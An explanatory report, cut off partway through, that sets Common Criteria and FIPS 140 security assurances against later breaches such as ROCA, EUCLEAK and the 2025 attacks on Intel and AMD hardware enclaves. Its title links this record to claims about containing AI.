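# Security assurances and later breaches: the record, and what it implies for claims about containing AI

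## What is a security assurance, and when does a later breach count against it?

A security assurance is a dated statement, with its grounds, by a named designer, evaluator or authority that a system resists a stated kind of attack. Governments and banks rely on such statements because they can rarely check the systems themselves. A ministry that buys a firewall cannot take it apart, and a bank's customers know even less about the chip in their card. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) treats this as an old economic problem in which bad products drive out good ones because buyers cannot measure quality.

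Organised assurance for computers goes back to 1970, when a US Defense Department task force under Willis Ware recommended that expert staff inspect and test any machine that handled classified information. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) trace the main certification standards in banking to that report and note that researchers still regularly find flaws in certified products.

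A breach is a public demonstration or a real attack that defeats the protection a system should give. Many breaches refute an assurance, but not all do, because an assurance covers only certain attackers and a certain version of a product. If a breach falls outside those limits, the assurance is still true. To judge a case, one has to know what the original assurance covered.

### The parts of an assurance

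Every assurance protects some asset, such as the key inside a payment card or the files on a server, against only the attackers and attacks listed in its threat model. The Common Criteria (2022), the international standard under which laboratories evaluate security products and governments certify them, defines a threat as a combination of an attacker, an asset and a harmful action. One example is a hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment, paid for the job, who remotely copies confidential files from a company network. If the same hacker had physical access to the server, that would be a different threat, which the assurance may not cover.

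A threat model also rests on assumptions about the product's surroundings, such as that users do not write down their passwords or that nobody connects the product to an untrusted network. Evaluators accept these assumptions without testing them, although they may reject one that is unrealistic for the type of product. The choice of threats gets even less scrutiny, because the standard takes the definition of the security problem as given and the evaluation does not cover how a vendor arrived at its list of threats.

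An assurance also needs evidence, a body that vouches for it, and a period. A Common Criteria certificate usually stays on the official list for five years, or two in the United States, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022). That period is a rule about listing, not a prediction that the product will resist attack for that long. The standard's drafters write that the discovery of previously unknown errors or vulnerabilities is "probable" once a product is in operation, and that the old results no longer hold when the developer responds to one.

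### Grounds for confidence

The easiest way to support a security assurance is with a design argument, in which the designer reasons that a mechanism blocks the attack. Anything the designer overlooks will be missing from the argument. In a laboratory evaluation, outsiders spend a fixed amount of effort looking for flaws and then write a report. The amount is sometimes small. Anderson and his colleagues had two person-weeks to evaluate a burglar alarm meant for small shops and houses.

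Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product met a written security standard. What it adds to laboratory testing is mostly a second review, in which the body reads the laboratory's report and can send it back. Testing samples a few cases, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every case within a model, but its conclusions apply only within that model.

The remaining ground for assurance is that a product has survived attack. Anderson's rough measure for a new product is whether capable and motivated people have attacked it enough, though he asks how anyone would define "enough". This is the one ground that can keep growing after the sale, but it provides no assurance if nobody has tried to break the product. Anderson also calls one-off evaluation moribund, and thinks what counts now is how long and how diligently the vendor will patch. That view fits phones better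 than chips already in the field. Vendors also still buy certificates, and by his count the official list held 1,472 certified products in 2020.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation runs

From 1985 to 2000, National Security Agency staff evaluated products at taxpayers' expense under the Orange Book, the first serious American evaluation scheme. An evaluation could take two or three years, and according to Anderson, evaluated products were always obsolete. European governments instead let vendors arrange the evaluations. The Common Criteria, drafted mostly in 1994 and 1995, adopted the European model.

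The vendor first writes a security target. This document lists the assets, threats, assumptions and security functions, and it defines the boundary of the part of the product under evaluation. Evaluators examine only what lies inside that boundary. A vendor may start from a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a class of products such as smartcards or firewalls.

The vendor then chooses and pays an accredited laboratory, which Murdoch and colleagues call a clear conflict of interest. The certification body also has to be paid. TrustCB, one such body, says the sponsor, who pays for the certification and gets to use the certificate, is typically the developer. Laboratory staff set up the product using the vendor's instructions, run the prescribed tests and search for vulnerabilities. The vendor can fix what they find during the evaluation, according to the CC Users Forum's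 *What is the CC evaluation process?*, so a pass applies to the product after those fixes.

The laboratory's technical report goes to a national scheme, which makes the official judgement. In Japan, the agency IPA runs the scheme. It reviews the report, raises any problems with the laboratory, and then issues a certification report and a certificate. Patel (2026), who used to evaluate products at an American laboratory, writes in *SoK* that the whole process takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. More than thirty countries recognise the result.

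According to Patel, a certificate means that an accredited laboratory examined one version of one product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. The certificate does not cover the next version or a different configuration, and a product can be certified even if nobody examined its most-used features.

Anyone who wants to hold an assurance against somebody has to establish who gave it, and it is easy to lose track of whether the government took part. APACS, a British banking body, approved card-payment terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated". Murdoch and colleagues found that a licensed laboratory had tested one of them, but that no certifying authority had ever taken part.

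### What the levels measure

Common Criteria certificates use two scales. The evaluation assurance level, EAL1 to EAL7, grades how much evidence the vendor supplies and how deeply evaluators examine it. The vulnerability-analysis level, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, grades the search for weaknesses and specifies the attacker the product must resist. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 specify the same attacker, but AVA_VAN.2 requires a deeper search. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) links the two scales.

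| Level | Official description | AVA_VAN | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | 1 | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | 2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | 2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | 3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | 4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | 5 | High |
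| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | 5 | High |

"Basic" and "high" are levels of attack potential, the standard's measure of the effort an attack needs. Evaluators calculate it from the time, expertise and equipment the attack requires, and from the attacker's knowledge of the product and opportunity to access it.

A higher EAL does not always mean that a product was evaluated against a stronger attacker. EAL3 requires more evidence than EAL2 but assumes the same attacker, and the same is true of EAL7 compared with EAL6. Vendors can also raise individual requirements above the package, which the plus sign in "EAL4+" indicates, so two products with that label may have been evaluated against quite different attackers. The AVA_VAN level is therefore more useful for deciding whether a breach falls within a claim.

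Under the standard's evaluation methodology, also part of the Common Criteria (2022), evaluators need not test for attacks above the chosen level. If they find one anyway, they record it as a "residual vulnerability" and the product still passes. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, adds that the procedure tends to disregard attacks two or more steps above the level. The laboratory's technical report is not published, so a laboratory and a government may know of a weakness in a certified product that the buyer can learn about only if the public summary mentions it.

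Not every scheme uses these levels. The American scheme has dropped EALs and holds every product in a category to the same protection profile. European Union law uses "substantial" and "high" assurance. ETSI's *Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025) defines "substantial" by attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" by attackers with significant skills and resources. These labels also describe an attacker without giving the chance that the attacker will fail.

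### FIPS 140

The United States has a separate standard, FIPS 140, for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. It dates from 1994 and has four levels. Anderson considers level 3 easy to obtain, because sealing the circuit in epoxy is enough, and level 4 so hard that only a few devices have reached it. The procedure resembles that of the Common Criteria. The vendor picks and pays a licensed laboratory, and a government programme under NIST, the US standards institute, validates the result. The laboratory must pay NIST's fee before the review starts, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*.

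The current version, FIPS 140-3, took effect in September 2019 and draws its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790:2012. NIST let validations under the older FIPS 140-2 run for five years or until September 21, 2026, whichever came first. A FIPS 140 validation covers the module, but not flaws in the applications that a bank later runs on it.

### Four verdicts

A hypothetical company makes an electronic door controller. In March 2020 it states, based on a laboratory report, that nobody who has the device for one day and uses equipment worth less than $10,000 can extract its secret key. Four things may happen next.

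- *Broken within its claim*: an attack that the assurance covered defeats the system. In 2022 two students extract the key in an afternoon with $800 of equipment.
- *Bypassed outside its claim*: an attack that the threat model had excluded defeats the system. A national laboratory obtains the key after a month's work with a million-dollar microscope.
- *Not deployed as assured*: the promised protection was absent or misconfigured in use. A hotel installs the controllers with key protection switched off, and a burglar copies the key.
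- *Held so far*: nobody has reported a breach of the claim despite serious attempts. By 2026 three university groups have attacked the controller within the stated limits and published their failures.

When a new flaw comes to light, the Common Criteria allow the developer either to correct the product or to rewrite the security target to exclude the flaw. Judging a breach by the rewritten target would turn a broken claim into a bypassed one after the fact, so a breach should be judged by the target in force when the attack succeeded.

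A vendor can also write a threat model so narrow that it excludes every realistic attack. Any realistic breach then counts as "bypassed outside its claim", which means the vendor's statement held but was of little use to the owner. A measure of how often protection fails has to include these cases too, counted separately from broken claims.

The verdict on deployment follows the Ware report's distinction between certifying a design and certifying an installation. Murdoch and colleagues say that both FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria certify designs, so neither shows that the hotel switched the protection on.

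### Demonstrations, attacks and dates

A laboratory demonstration shows that an attack works and how much time and equipment it takes, but not that anyone has been harmed by it. An attack on real victims also shows that somebody found it worth doing. Either can refute an assurance, because the assurance was that the system would resist attack. The difference matters a great deal when estimating harm, however, and a record that mixes the two will mislead. Demonstrations do not always come first. Criminals were already carrying out similar attacks on one British payment terminal before Murdoch and his colleagues published theirs.

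A case enters the record only if it has a dated claim and a later, dated public finding. The claim must have a named source and state what the system resists. The finding may be a breach or, for a system that has held, a published account of serious attempts that failed. This rule excludes advertising slogans and rumours. It also excludes breaches that victims or intelligence agencies have kept secret, so the public record can only understate how often systems have been breached.

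### Why "secure" cannot be scored

Anderson defines assurance as an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way. Certificates contain no such estimate. An evaluation finds only that the product met its requirements or did not, so it is hard to tell afterwards how good the judgement was. If a maker calls a chip "secure" and somebody breaks it twelve years later, the maker can answer that lasting twelve years was a success, because "secure" did not specify how long the chip would resist attack.

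A stated probability of a breach within a set period can be tested, but only over many cases, because a single breach proves very little either way. An evaluator is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose an evaluator gives each of twenty products a 10% chance of a breach within five years. If the evaluator is perfectly calibrated and the products fail independently, the expected number of breaches is two, but there is about a 12% chance of none and about a 1% chance of six or more. Six or more breaches would therefore be good reason to distrust the evaluator.

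Leaving the time period out of an assurance is as harmful as leaving out the probability. A 2% chance of a breach each year means about a 10% chance over five years and 33% over twenty.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a comparable group of past cases. If attackers broke eight of a hundred similar chips within five years of certification, 8% is a sensible starting estimate for the next chip, before anyone examines it individually. The hard part is finding a comparable group. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* reports that the Common Criteria lists held 1,619 current and 3,226 archived products by December 2021. These range from smartcards to fax machines. A famous breach adds one to the count of failures, but that count has to be divided by all the products in the group, including those that hardly anyone writes about. Outsiders may never have seriously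 attacked many of these.

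## What happened to certified smartcards and security chips?

Smartcards and security chips come closest, among certified products, to a group comparable enough for calculating a base rate. They do one narrow job, and their makers put them through the strictest Common Criteria evaluations. Some companies also attack them as a business.

A security chip, or secure element, creates a secret key and keeps it inside. When a bank or website wants proof that the right card is present, it sends the chip a number, and the chip returns a digital signature that only the key could have produced. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The maker promises that the secret key stays inside the chip even when an attacker has the card on a workbench. The promise therefore covers side-channel attacks, which try to work out the key from the chip's timing, power use or radio emissions.

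Bank cards, passports and many phones contain such chips. Most computers have one too, called a trusted platform module (TPM), which protects the keys used for start-up and disk encryption.

### EUCLEAK

In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the chip-testing company NinjaLab showed that he could copy a secret key out of a YubiKey, a USB device that people use to log in to online accounts. The YubiKey relies on the SLE78, a chip that Infineon designed for banking and identity cards. Infineon advertised the chip as fit for certification up to EAL6+ (Roche, *EUCLEAK* slides, 2024).

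The fault was in Infineon's cryptographic library, the software on the chip that computes signatures. The duration of one step varied slightly with a secret number, and the chip's radio emission showed the difference. Infineon's programmers had hidden the number behind a random mask, but the mask was too short.

Roche estimates that the flaw had been in Infineon's chips for more than 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the chips and the faulty part of the library passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the rest. Counting by chip family, he finds 77 certification reports and 27 smaller updates. BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, issued more than half of the certificates.

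The 80 evaluations were probably far from independent. The laboratories were examining closely related code from one vendor, and the next laboratory might well have overlooked whatever the first did not think to look for. If each evaluation had been a fresh attempt to break the library, 80 passes would be overwhelming evidence of its security. With an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw each time, the chance that all 80 would miss it is about one in 4,600.

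To exploit the flaw, an attacker must have the device, open its plastic case and record the chip's emissions for a few minutes. The computation afterwards took Roche about a day, and he thinks better software could cut that to under an hour. Roche's equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey he used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, though he is confident that the cheaper one would have worked. Each online account has its own key, so an attacker must repeat the recording for every account, and often needs the victim's password as well.

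Finding the flaw was much harder than using it. Roche began in early 2022, failed to get a working attack, closed the project in the summer of 2023 and resumed it in 2024. He succeeded in March on a smartcard with a similar chip, and in April on the YubiKey. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group later reproduced the attack in two weeks, using laboratory-built equipment. Rating an attack by the effort behind its first success will therefore overestimate the effort later attackers need.

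Nobody has a complete list of the affected products. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) lists the YubiKey 5 and Security Key series with firmware older than 5.7, and the YubiHSM 2, which stores keys for organisations. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) adds the company's iShield Key 1. Roche also found strong signs of the flaw in two other Infineon products, the Optiga Trust M and the Optiga TPM, but did not carry out the full attack on either. He suspects that every Infineon chip running the company's own library is affected. That could include chips in some passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars, none of which he tested. Large card makers usually write their own libraries, and cards that use those are not affected.

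Yubico rated the flaw "moderate", at 4.9 out of 10 for severity, and did not start a replacement programme. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, it refused customers who asked for an exchange. Customers cannot fix the old keys either, because Yubico blocks firmware updates, which it says can introduce new vulnerabilities. Keys sold with firmware 5.7, released in May 2024, run Yubico's own library, which the company was already switching to when Roche contacted it. Yubico and Roche both advise people to keep using the old keys, because they still protect against phishing, the everyday danger.

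BSI had certified the chips, and Germany had apparently used the SLE78 in identity documents from 2013 to 2020. After investigating, BSI announced that German identity cards, passports and residence permits were safe from the attack because none of them combined an Infineon chip with Infineon's library. It also issued three new certificates for updated TPM firmware, as heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported. A BSI spokesperson added that some other products could be updated, while the rest might be handled through risk management.

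Germany's health system was stricter. Doctors there sign documents electronically with a personal smartcard, and some of these cards, made by Idemia, had the flaw. Gematik, the agency responsible for the country's digital health network, withdrew approval for the cards in January 2025. One supplier, SHC+Care, sued and won, and a higher court upheld the ruling. heise online's *Digital Health* reports that the court saw no acute danger, because an attacker would have needed the card, its PIN, special equipment and expert knowledge. Even so, a dentists' chamber, ZKN (2025), told its members to exchange the cards by June 30, 2026, and the software company medatixx told customers in *Einschränkungen beim Einsatz der elektronischen Signatur mittels eHBA* that the suppliers had blocked the cards.

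EUCLEAK counts as a breach of what the certification claimed to cover. AVA_VAN.5 is the grade for resistance to attackers with high attack potential, and evaluators routinely test these chips for side channels. Roche, Yubico and BSI have not reported any real victims.

### ROCA

Seven years earlier, researchers had found a flaw in Infineon's library that attackers could exploit without access to the card. The flaw affected RSA, a widely used method in which the secret is two very large prime numbers and the public key contains their product. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from the product.

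Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon used a shortcut called Fast Prime. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, the 2017 paper by Nemec, Sys and colleagues that gave ROCA its name, showed that the shortcut produced only primes of one special form. For a 512-bit key, this shrank the pool of candidates for each prime from about 2<sup>256</sup> numbers to about 2<sup>99</sup>. Using the primes' special form, the researchers could compute the secret key from the public one.

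*Public disclosure*, by the CRoCS research centre at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, estimates that breaking a weak 1024-bit key would cost $40 to $80 in rented computing. Breaking a 2048-bit key, the most common length at the time, would cost $20,000 to $40,000. Anyone could recognise a weak key within microseconds, so an attacker with a list of public keys could choose targets before spending any money. EUCLEAK, by contrast, requires an attacker to steal each device.

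The affected chips held Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+ and FIPS 140-2 validations. The faulty code dates from 2012 at the latest, at least five years before the public disclosure in October 2017. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* puts the first use of Fast Prime at around 2010, "after thorough reviews". The company also says that BSI had certified the function, and that nobody knew of or discovered a mathematical weakness during certification.

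That is a fair defence of Infineon's good faith, but it does little to defend the evaluation. The researchers had no source code and did not take the chip apart. They noticed the pattern by generating a large number of keys on cards, exporting them and analysing them statistically, which an evaluation laboratory could also have done. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied the library without source code even for certification. Roche states that laboratories do see the source code, so either the practice has changed or the two papers refer to different stages of the process.

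The press report *Millions of high-security crypto keys crippled by newly discovered flaw* traces ROCA to version 1.02.013 of the library and links to a BSI certification report for one chip. Roche developed EUCLEAK on a smartcard that contained the same chip model and a library with the same version number. According to Roche, BSI last certified that combination in 2020, at EAL6+. So evaluators certified Infineon's library again three years after one serious flaw in it became public, while it still contained another.

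ROCA caused the most trouble in Estonia, where residents use their identity cards to sign documents and to reach nearly 5,000 public and private services. About 800,000 cards had the flaw, in a country of 1.3 million people. The researchers told Infineon on February 1, 2017, but Estonia found out only in August. *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), a review by the country's Information System Authority (RIA), reports that vendors and international warning systems both failed and that the news came from the researchers.

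Estonian officials first tried to reassure people. The Register's *Kurat võtku! Estonia identifies security risk in almost 750,000 ID cards* (2017) reports that the government called the risk theoretical, said it knew of no misuse and considered the cards safe for logging in and signing. According to the digital rights group EDRi (2017), the police described the cards as "completely secure". Yet the authorities had already closed the public database of keys as a precaution, since the attack needed only a public key. Within weeks they backed down and suspended about 760,000 certificates, without which the cards could not sign anything.

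Recovery was quick for an incident of this kind. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that about 330,000 cards had new software by December 8, a month after the suspension, and that owners could install it from home. RIA also credits some luck in the card's design, because the firmware contained several cryptographic libraries and Estonia would have suffered much more with only one.

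RIA names ten other places whose identity documents used chips with the flaw, including Slovakia, Spain, Taiwan and Brazil. TPMs in computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu also had it, and Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* confirms that it weakened some uses of the YubiKey 4. RIA estimates that the flaw affected at least a billion chips, while Nemec and colleagues estimate at least tens of millions of devices.

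Infineon itself said that BSI had certified the function that failed, so ROCA also counts as a failure within the scope of the certification. Neither the researchers nor the Estonian authorities have reported a theft or forgery that used it.

Estonia then had a second scandal within a year, and this time the chip was not at fault. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reports that the secret keys of more than 70,000 cards were generated outside the chip and then copied onto it. Someone had set up the machines that way to avoid long queues. The manufacturer denied wrongdoing. The owner's security depended on the key never having existed outside the chip, which a certificate for the chip could not ensure. The verdict for this case is "not deployed as assured."

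### Google's Titan key and TPM-FAIL

Before it turned to Infineon, NinjaLab attacked a chip from a competitor, the Dutch manufacturer NXP. The attack, published in 2021, targeted Google's Titan Security Key, a login device much like the YubiKey, which contained a P5x chip. It was also a side-channel attack on the software that computes signatures, and it took about ten hours with the device in hand and six more of computation.

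The P5x family had last passed a Common Criteria evaluation in 2015. NinjaLab's attack defeated a kind of protection that the evaluators had examined, but the certificate had probably expired by the time NinjaLab published, if it ran for the usual five years. A strict reader could therefore refuse to count the attack. However, people still carried Titan keys with the chip inside, and they had no reason to know that the certificate had an end date. This report therefore classifies the case as broken within its claim, with a reservation about the date.

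Roche names ROCA and TPM-FAIL as the most important recent cases of independent researchers finding flaws that highly skilled laboratories had missed. TPM-FAIL, which Moghimi and colleagues presented in 2020, was another timing attack, this time on TPMs.

| Case | Certification | Time to public discovery | Access to the device | Verdict | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | Common Criteria EAL5+; FIPS 140-2 | At least 5 years | None | Broken within its claim | None reported |
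| Estonian keys made outside the chip | The chip's certificate did not cover this step | Under investigation within a year of ROCA | Not relevant | Not deployed as assured | None reported |
| Titan key (2021) | Common Criteria, last in 2015 | 6 years after the last evaluation | About 10 hours | Broken within its claim, probably after it lapsed | None reported |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | Common Criteria up to EAL6+, AVA_VAN.4 or 5 | About 14 years | A few minutes, plus opening the case | Broken within its claim | None reported |

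### How good is the certifiers' defence?

Makers and authorities have mostly answered that the attacks remained expensive. This is a good answer for an individual YubiKey owner, because a thief who wants one person's email has cheaper methods than an attack that needs an oscilloscope, and a victim who notices the loss can cancel the YubiKey. It is a weaker answer for organisations. Yubico warns in its advisory that an attacker could also extract the cryptographic key that a YubiKey uses to prove its make, and then pass off a counterfeit as genuine.

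€10,000 is a modest sum for a criminal group, let alone an intelligence service, so the cost of attack does not justify the AVA_VAN.5 certificates. The 1024-bit keys affected by ROCA cost less than $100 each to break, so the cost argument does not apply to them at all.

Certifiers can also say that a certificate applies to a date, and that no evaluator can test for attacks that nobody has invented. This argument fits the Titan key reasonably well, but it is harder to accept for EUCLEAK, because evaluators kept passing the library until 2024, the year Roche broke it. In the evaluators' defense, Roche knows of no earlier demonstration that this way of doing the calculation could leak a secret through a side channel, and he quotes a 2020 paper by Aldaya and colleagues that still described it as considered safe. But Roche was suspicious as soon as he saw that such a sensitive step took a varying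 amount of time. He still needed two years to turn that suspicion into an attack, longer than a paid laboratory will normally spend on one function.

On this reading, a certificate at the highest grade means that a chip resisted the attacks that evaluators knew of and had time to try. That is useful, and it may well explain why ordinary thieves have not emptied bank accounts by opening up cards. But a buyer would expect more from the phrase "high attack potential", and independent researchers look for exactly the attacks that evaluators did not know of or have time to try.

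Infineon had a corrected library ready by July 2024, though it neither confirmed nor denied to Roche that all its chips had the flaw. As of March 2025 it had still made no public statement, according to *EUCLEAK*, a later set of slides (Roche, 2025). The slides list corrected versions for the newer chip families and for TPMs, but none for the oldest family, which includes the SLE78. Most chips already in use cannot receive a library update, so they will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

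BSI has issued new certificates for Infineon chips since Roche's attack. A certification report from BSI (2025) for one family of chips covers four versions of the library, three of which Roche lists as affected and one as corrected. Certificates come with instructions for use, which may restrict the older versions, so the listing does not prove that BSI still accepts the faulty code. But a buyer who knows only that the chip is certified cannot tell which version of the library it contains. BSI (2026) certified further Infineon smartcard chips under the European Union's new scheme at AVA_VAN.5, the grade that the SLE78 held when Roche broke it.

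## Did hardware enclaves keep the promises made for them?

Hardware enclaves are a more ambitious design than smartcard chips, because they guard a whole program on someone else's computer rather than a few keys for the person carrying the card.

A hospital that rents a cloud server can encrypt patient records for storage and for transfer over the internet, but the server must decrypt them to work on them. The cloud company's administrators can then read the records, and so can anyone who has hacked the operating system. An enclave is a region of the processor that keeps code and data secret even from the operating system. *Innovative Instructions and Software Model for Isolated Execution* (McKeen, Alexandrovich and colleagues), the paper that introduced Intel's design, describes two barriers. Inside the processor, the hardware blocks software outside the enclave from accessing the enclave's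 data. When data leaves for the separate memory chips, the hardware encrypts it and adds a check that reveals tampering.

The hospital also needs to know that the enclave exists, since a dishonest host could run an ordinary program and keep a copy of the records. Remote attestation deals with this. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code it has loaded, and a small enclave from the manufacturer signs the fingerprint with an attestation key. The hospital checks the signature before sending anything secret. Anati, Gueron and colleagues (2013), in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, called such remote set-up critical for services delivered over the internet. The weak point is the attestation key. Anyone who steals one can sign the same statement about an unprotected program, and the hospital cannot tell the difference.

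### What Intel and AMD said at the start

Intel first sold its enclave technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), in 2015. Two years earlier it had published eight objectives for SGX, which Davenport and Ford (2014) reproduce in full. The last was to let applications keep code and data confidential "even when an attacker has physical control of the platform."

Technical slides from Intel (2015) were more exact. They describe an attacker who runs software on the machine to collect statistics on timing, power use and memory access, the software version of the side channels in smartcards, and state that "SGX does not defend against this adversary." But they say that forging an attestation is computationally infeasible, even for a "skilled hardware attacker."

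Intel gave a number for the strength of SGX's memory protection, which is rare for a security assurance. Anyone who altered the encrypted memory had to guess a 56-bit check value, and a wrong guess locked the memory until the machine restarted. There are 2<sup>56</sup> possible values, so at 1,000 guesses a second a forgery would take about two million years. The people who later broke SGX found ways around the check, and Intel left it out of the server version.

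AMD followed in 2016 with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which protects a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual computers on one physical machine and normally has full access to all of them. In a later edition of AMD's white paper, *AMD Memory Encryption*, Kaplan, Powell and Woller (2021) wrote that the threat model covered an attacker who controls the hypervisor and "may also have physical access to the machine." They added that even a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre would be unable to get at a customer's data. An early critique, *AMD SEV attack surface* (2016), pointed out that the hypervisor could no longer read the virtual machine's memory but still controlled how the machine ran.

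### Software attacks, from 2018

Within two years, an attack called SEVered (2018) showed that a malicious hypervisor could use that control to rearrange a virtual machine's memory and make the machine output its own data unencrypted.

SEVered broke a protection that AMD was claiming for SEV when the attack appeared. In a paper for cloud users, AMD (2018) illustrated the danger with a rogue administrator who steals credit card numbers from a virtual machine's memory with a single command. AMD's later account of SEV would excuse the failure. In a white paper on an improved version, SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) wrote that the original SEV had assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, meaning one that might contain bugs but whose operator was honest.

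Foreshadow, which researchers disclosed in August 2018, was a software-only attack on Intel's SGX. Processors save time by working ahead on instructions before they finish checking permissions, and Foreshadow used this to read the contents of enclaves. The researchers extracted the key from the Intel enclave that signs attestations and could then vouch for enclaves that did not exist.

Foreshadow counts as a break within Intel's claims for SGX, even though it recovered data through differences in timing and Intel had excluded side channels. The exclusion in Intel's 2015 slides covered attackers who gather statistics and deduce characteristics of the software from them. Foreshadow copied out the secrets themselves and made possible the forgery that Intel had called infeasible in the slides. Intel had also used formal verification, a mathematical check of the design against its objectives,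 and said it had found critical bugs that way. The checks covered the rules of SGX, but the flaw was in how the processor carried out instructions.

Researchers found new attacks almost every year after Foreshadow. In 2019, ZombieLoad and RIDL leaked data from a processor's internal buffers, and Plundervolt used software to lower the processor's voltage until an enclave made calculation errors. ÆPIC Leak followed in 2022 and Downfall in 2023. One sentence in *SGX.fail* cites twelve papers on attacks against SGX and seven on attacks against SEV, and the paper concludes that researchers had attacked nearly every kind of enclave in use.

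AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect virtual machines from malicious hypervisors. Its central guarantee was that a virtual machine reading a private page of memory "must always read the value it last wrote." In 2023 the CacheWarp attack clearly violated this guarantee by letting a malicious hypervisor undo some of those writes, so that the machine read an out-of-date value.

### Three attacks on the memory, 2025

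The attacks of 2025 used hardware, and they worked because enclaves had moved from laptops to servers. The first version of SGX protected only a small part of a computer's memory. To catch an attacker who changed the data or put back an old copy, it kept a tree of counters that the processor checked on each access. Cloud customers wanted to put entire applications into enclaves, and at that size the counters took up too much memory and time, so Intel dropped them from its servers.

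Intel did disclose this. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which Intel first published in March 2021, includes a table comparing the old and new protections. The table shows that the new version has no defence against an attacker with hardware who alters or replays memory. According to a note below it, secrecy holds only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once, and not while the system is changing it.

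The replacement encryption was deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. Someone watching the memory can therefore recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. Researchers knew about this weakness before 2025. Wilke, in a doctoral thesis on Intel's and AMD's server enclaves, used it to extract information through software, and AMD published guidance on it in 2022.

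All three attacks of 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

WireTap, disclosed on September 30, extracted an SGX attestation key, which defeated the proof that an enclave is genuine. The attack worked on Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors, which use DDR4 memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost of the set-up at about $1,000.

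Battering RAM worked on the same generation and cost less than $50. Its board also redirected memory accesses, which let the attacker read and change an enclave's contents.

TEE.fail, disclosed on October 28, extended the WireTap approach to newer machines with DDR5 memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. On these processors, the attack also defeated TDX, Intel's counterpart to SEV for whole virtual machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report that their equipment cost under $1,000, much of it second-hand, and that a hobbyist could assemble it with tweezers and a soldering iron. They forged attestations from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. They also extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, the Zen 5 generation.

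The low cost of the attacks undermined the security assurances about enclaves as much as the attacks themselves did. Enclave users had often replied to earlier research that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. One 2020 estimate put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, and AMD's paper from the same year called attacks on live memory "very complex." By 2025, the reported cost was about $1,000.

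### Did the promise cover physical attacks?

Neither Intel nor AMD accepted the 2025 attacks as failures. Intel (2025) replied that they fell outside the protection it had described in 2021, and declined to list the flaws in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD gave the same answer to TEE.fail. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to a report by a group that shares members with the Battering RAM team, AMD says it plans no mitigation because its published threat model excludes such an attack.

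The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves exist to deal with. The machine's owner can open the case at any time, and a customer who trusts the owner has much less need for an enclave.

On the wording alone, Intel has the better of this argument. The 2021 paper appeared more than four years before WireTap, so Intel did not change its claim in response to the attack. Yet the paper's introduction explains the demand for server enclaves by saying that hosts would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data." Only the comparison table, several pages later, shows that Intel's claim does not cover a host with a circuit board. Intel's 2013 objectives had promised confidentiality against that host, and anyone who relied on them would call WireTap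 a broken promise. Under the document in force in 2025, the three attacks bypassed Intel's protection but fell outside its claim.

AMD's case is weaker. Its 2020 paper excludes attacks on the integrity of live memory, and its threat table gives the example of an attacker who manipulates the memory connection while the virtual machine runs. That exclusion fits attacks that redirect memory, but TEE.fail only snoops on the memory interface. In the October 2021 edition of its white paper (by Kaplan and colleagues), published well after it set out those exclusions, AMD said that memory encryption gives strong protection against "DRAM interface snooping" and that SEV has the same physical benefits. AMD can answer that strong protection is not complete protection, and that SEV-SNP has its own threat model. But protection that can be defeated with second-hand equipment worth less than $1,000 is hard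 to call strong, so this part of TEE.fail counts as a break within AMD's claim, with a reservation about which document governs.

Marketing claims were broader than either company's fine print. Slides by Singh for AMD recommend SEV-SNP for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted," but the only physical attacks they list as prevented are offline ones, such as removing the memory chips and reading them elsewhere. Fortanix, which sells enclave software, tells developers that programs in an enclave are "fully isolated."

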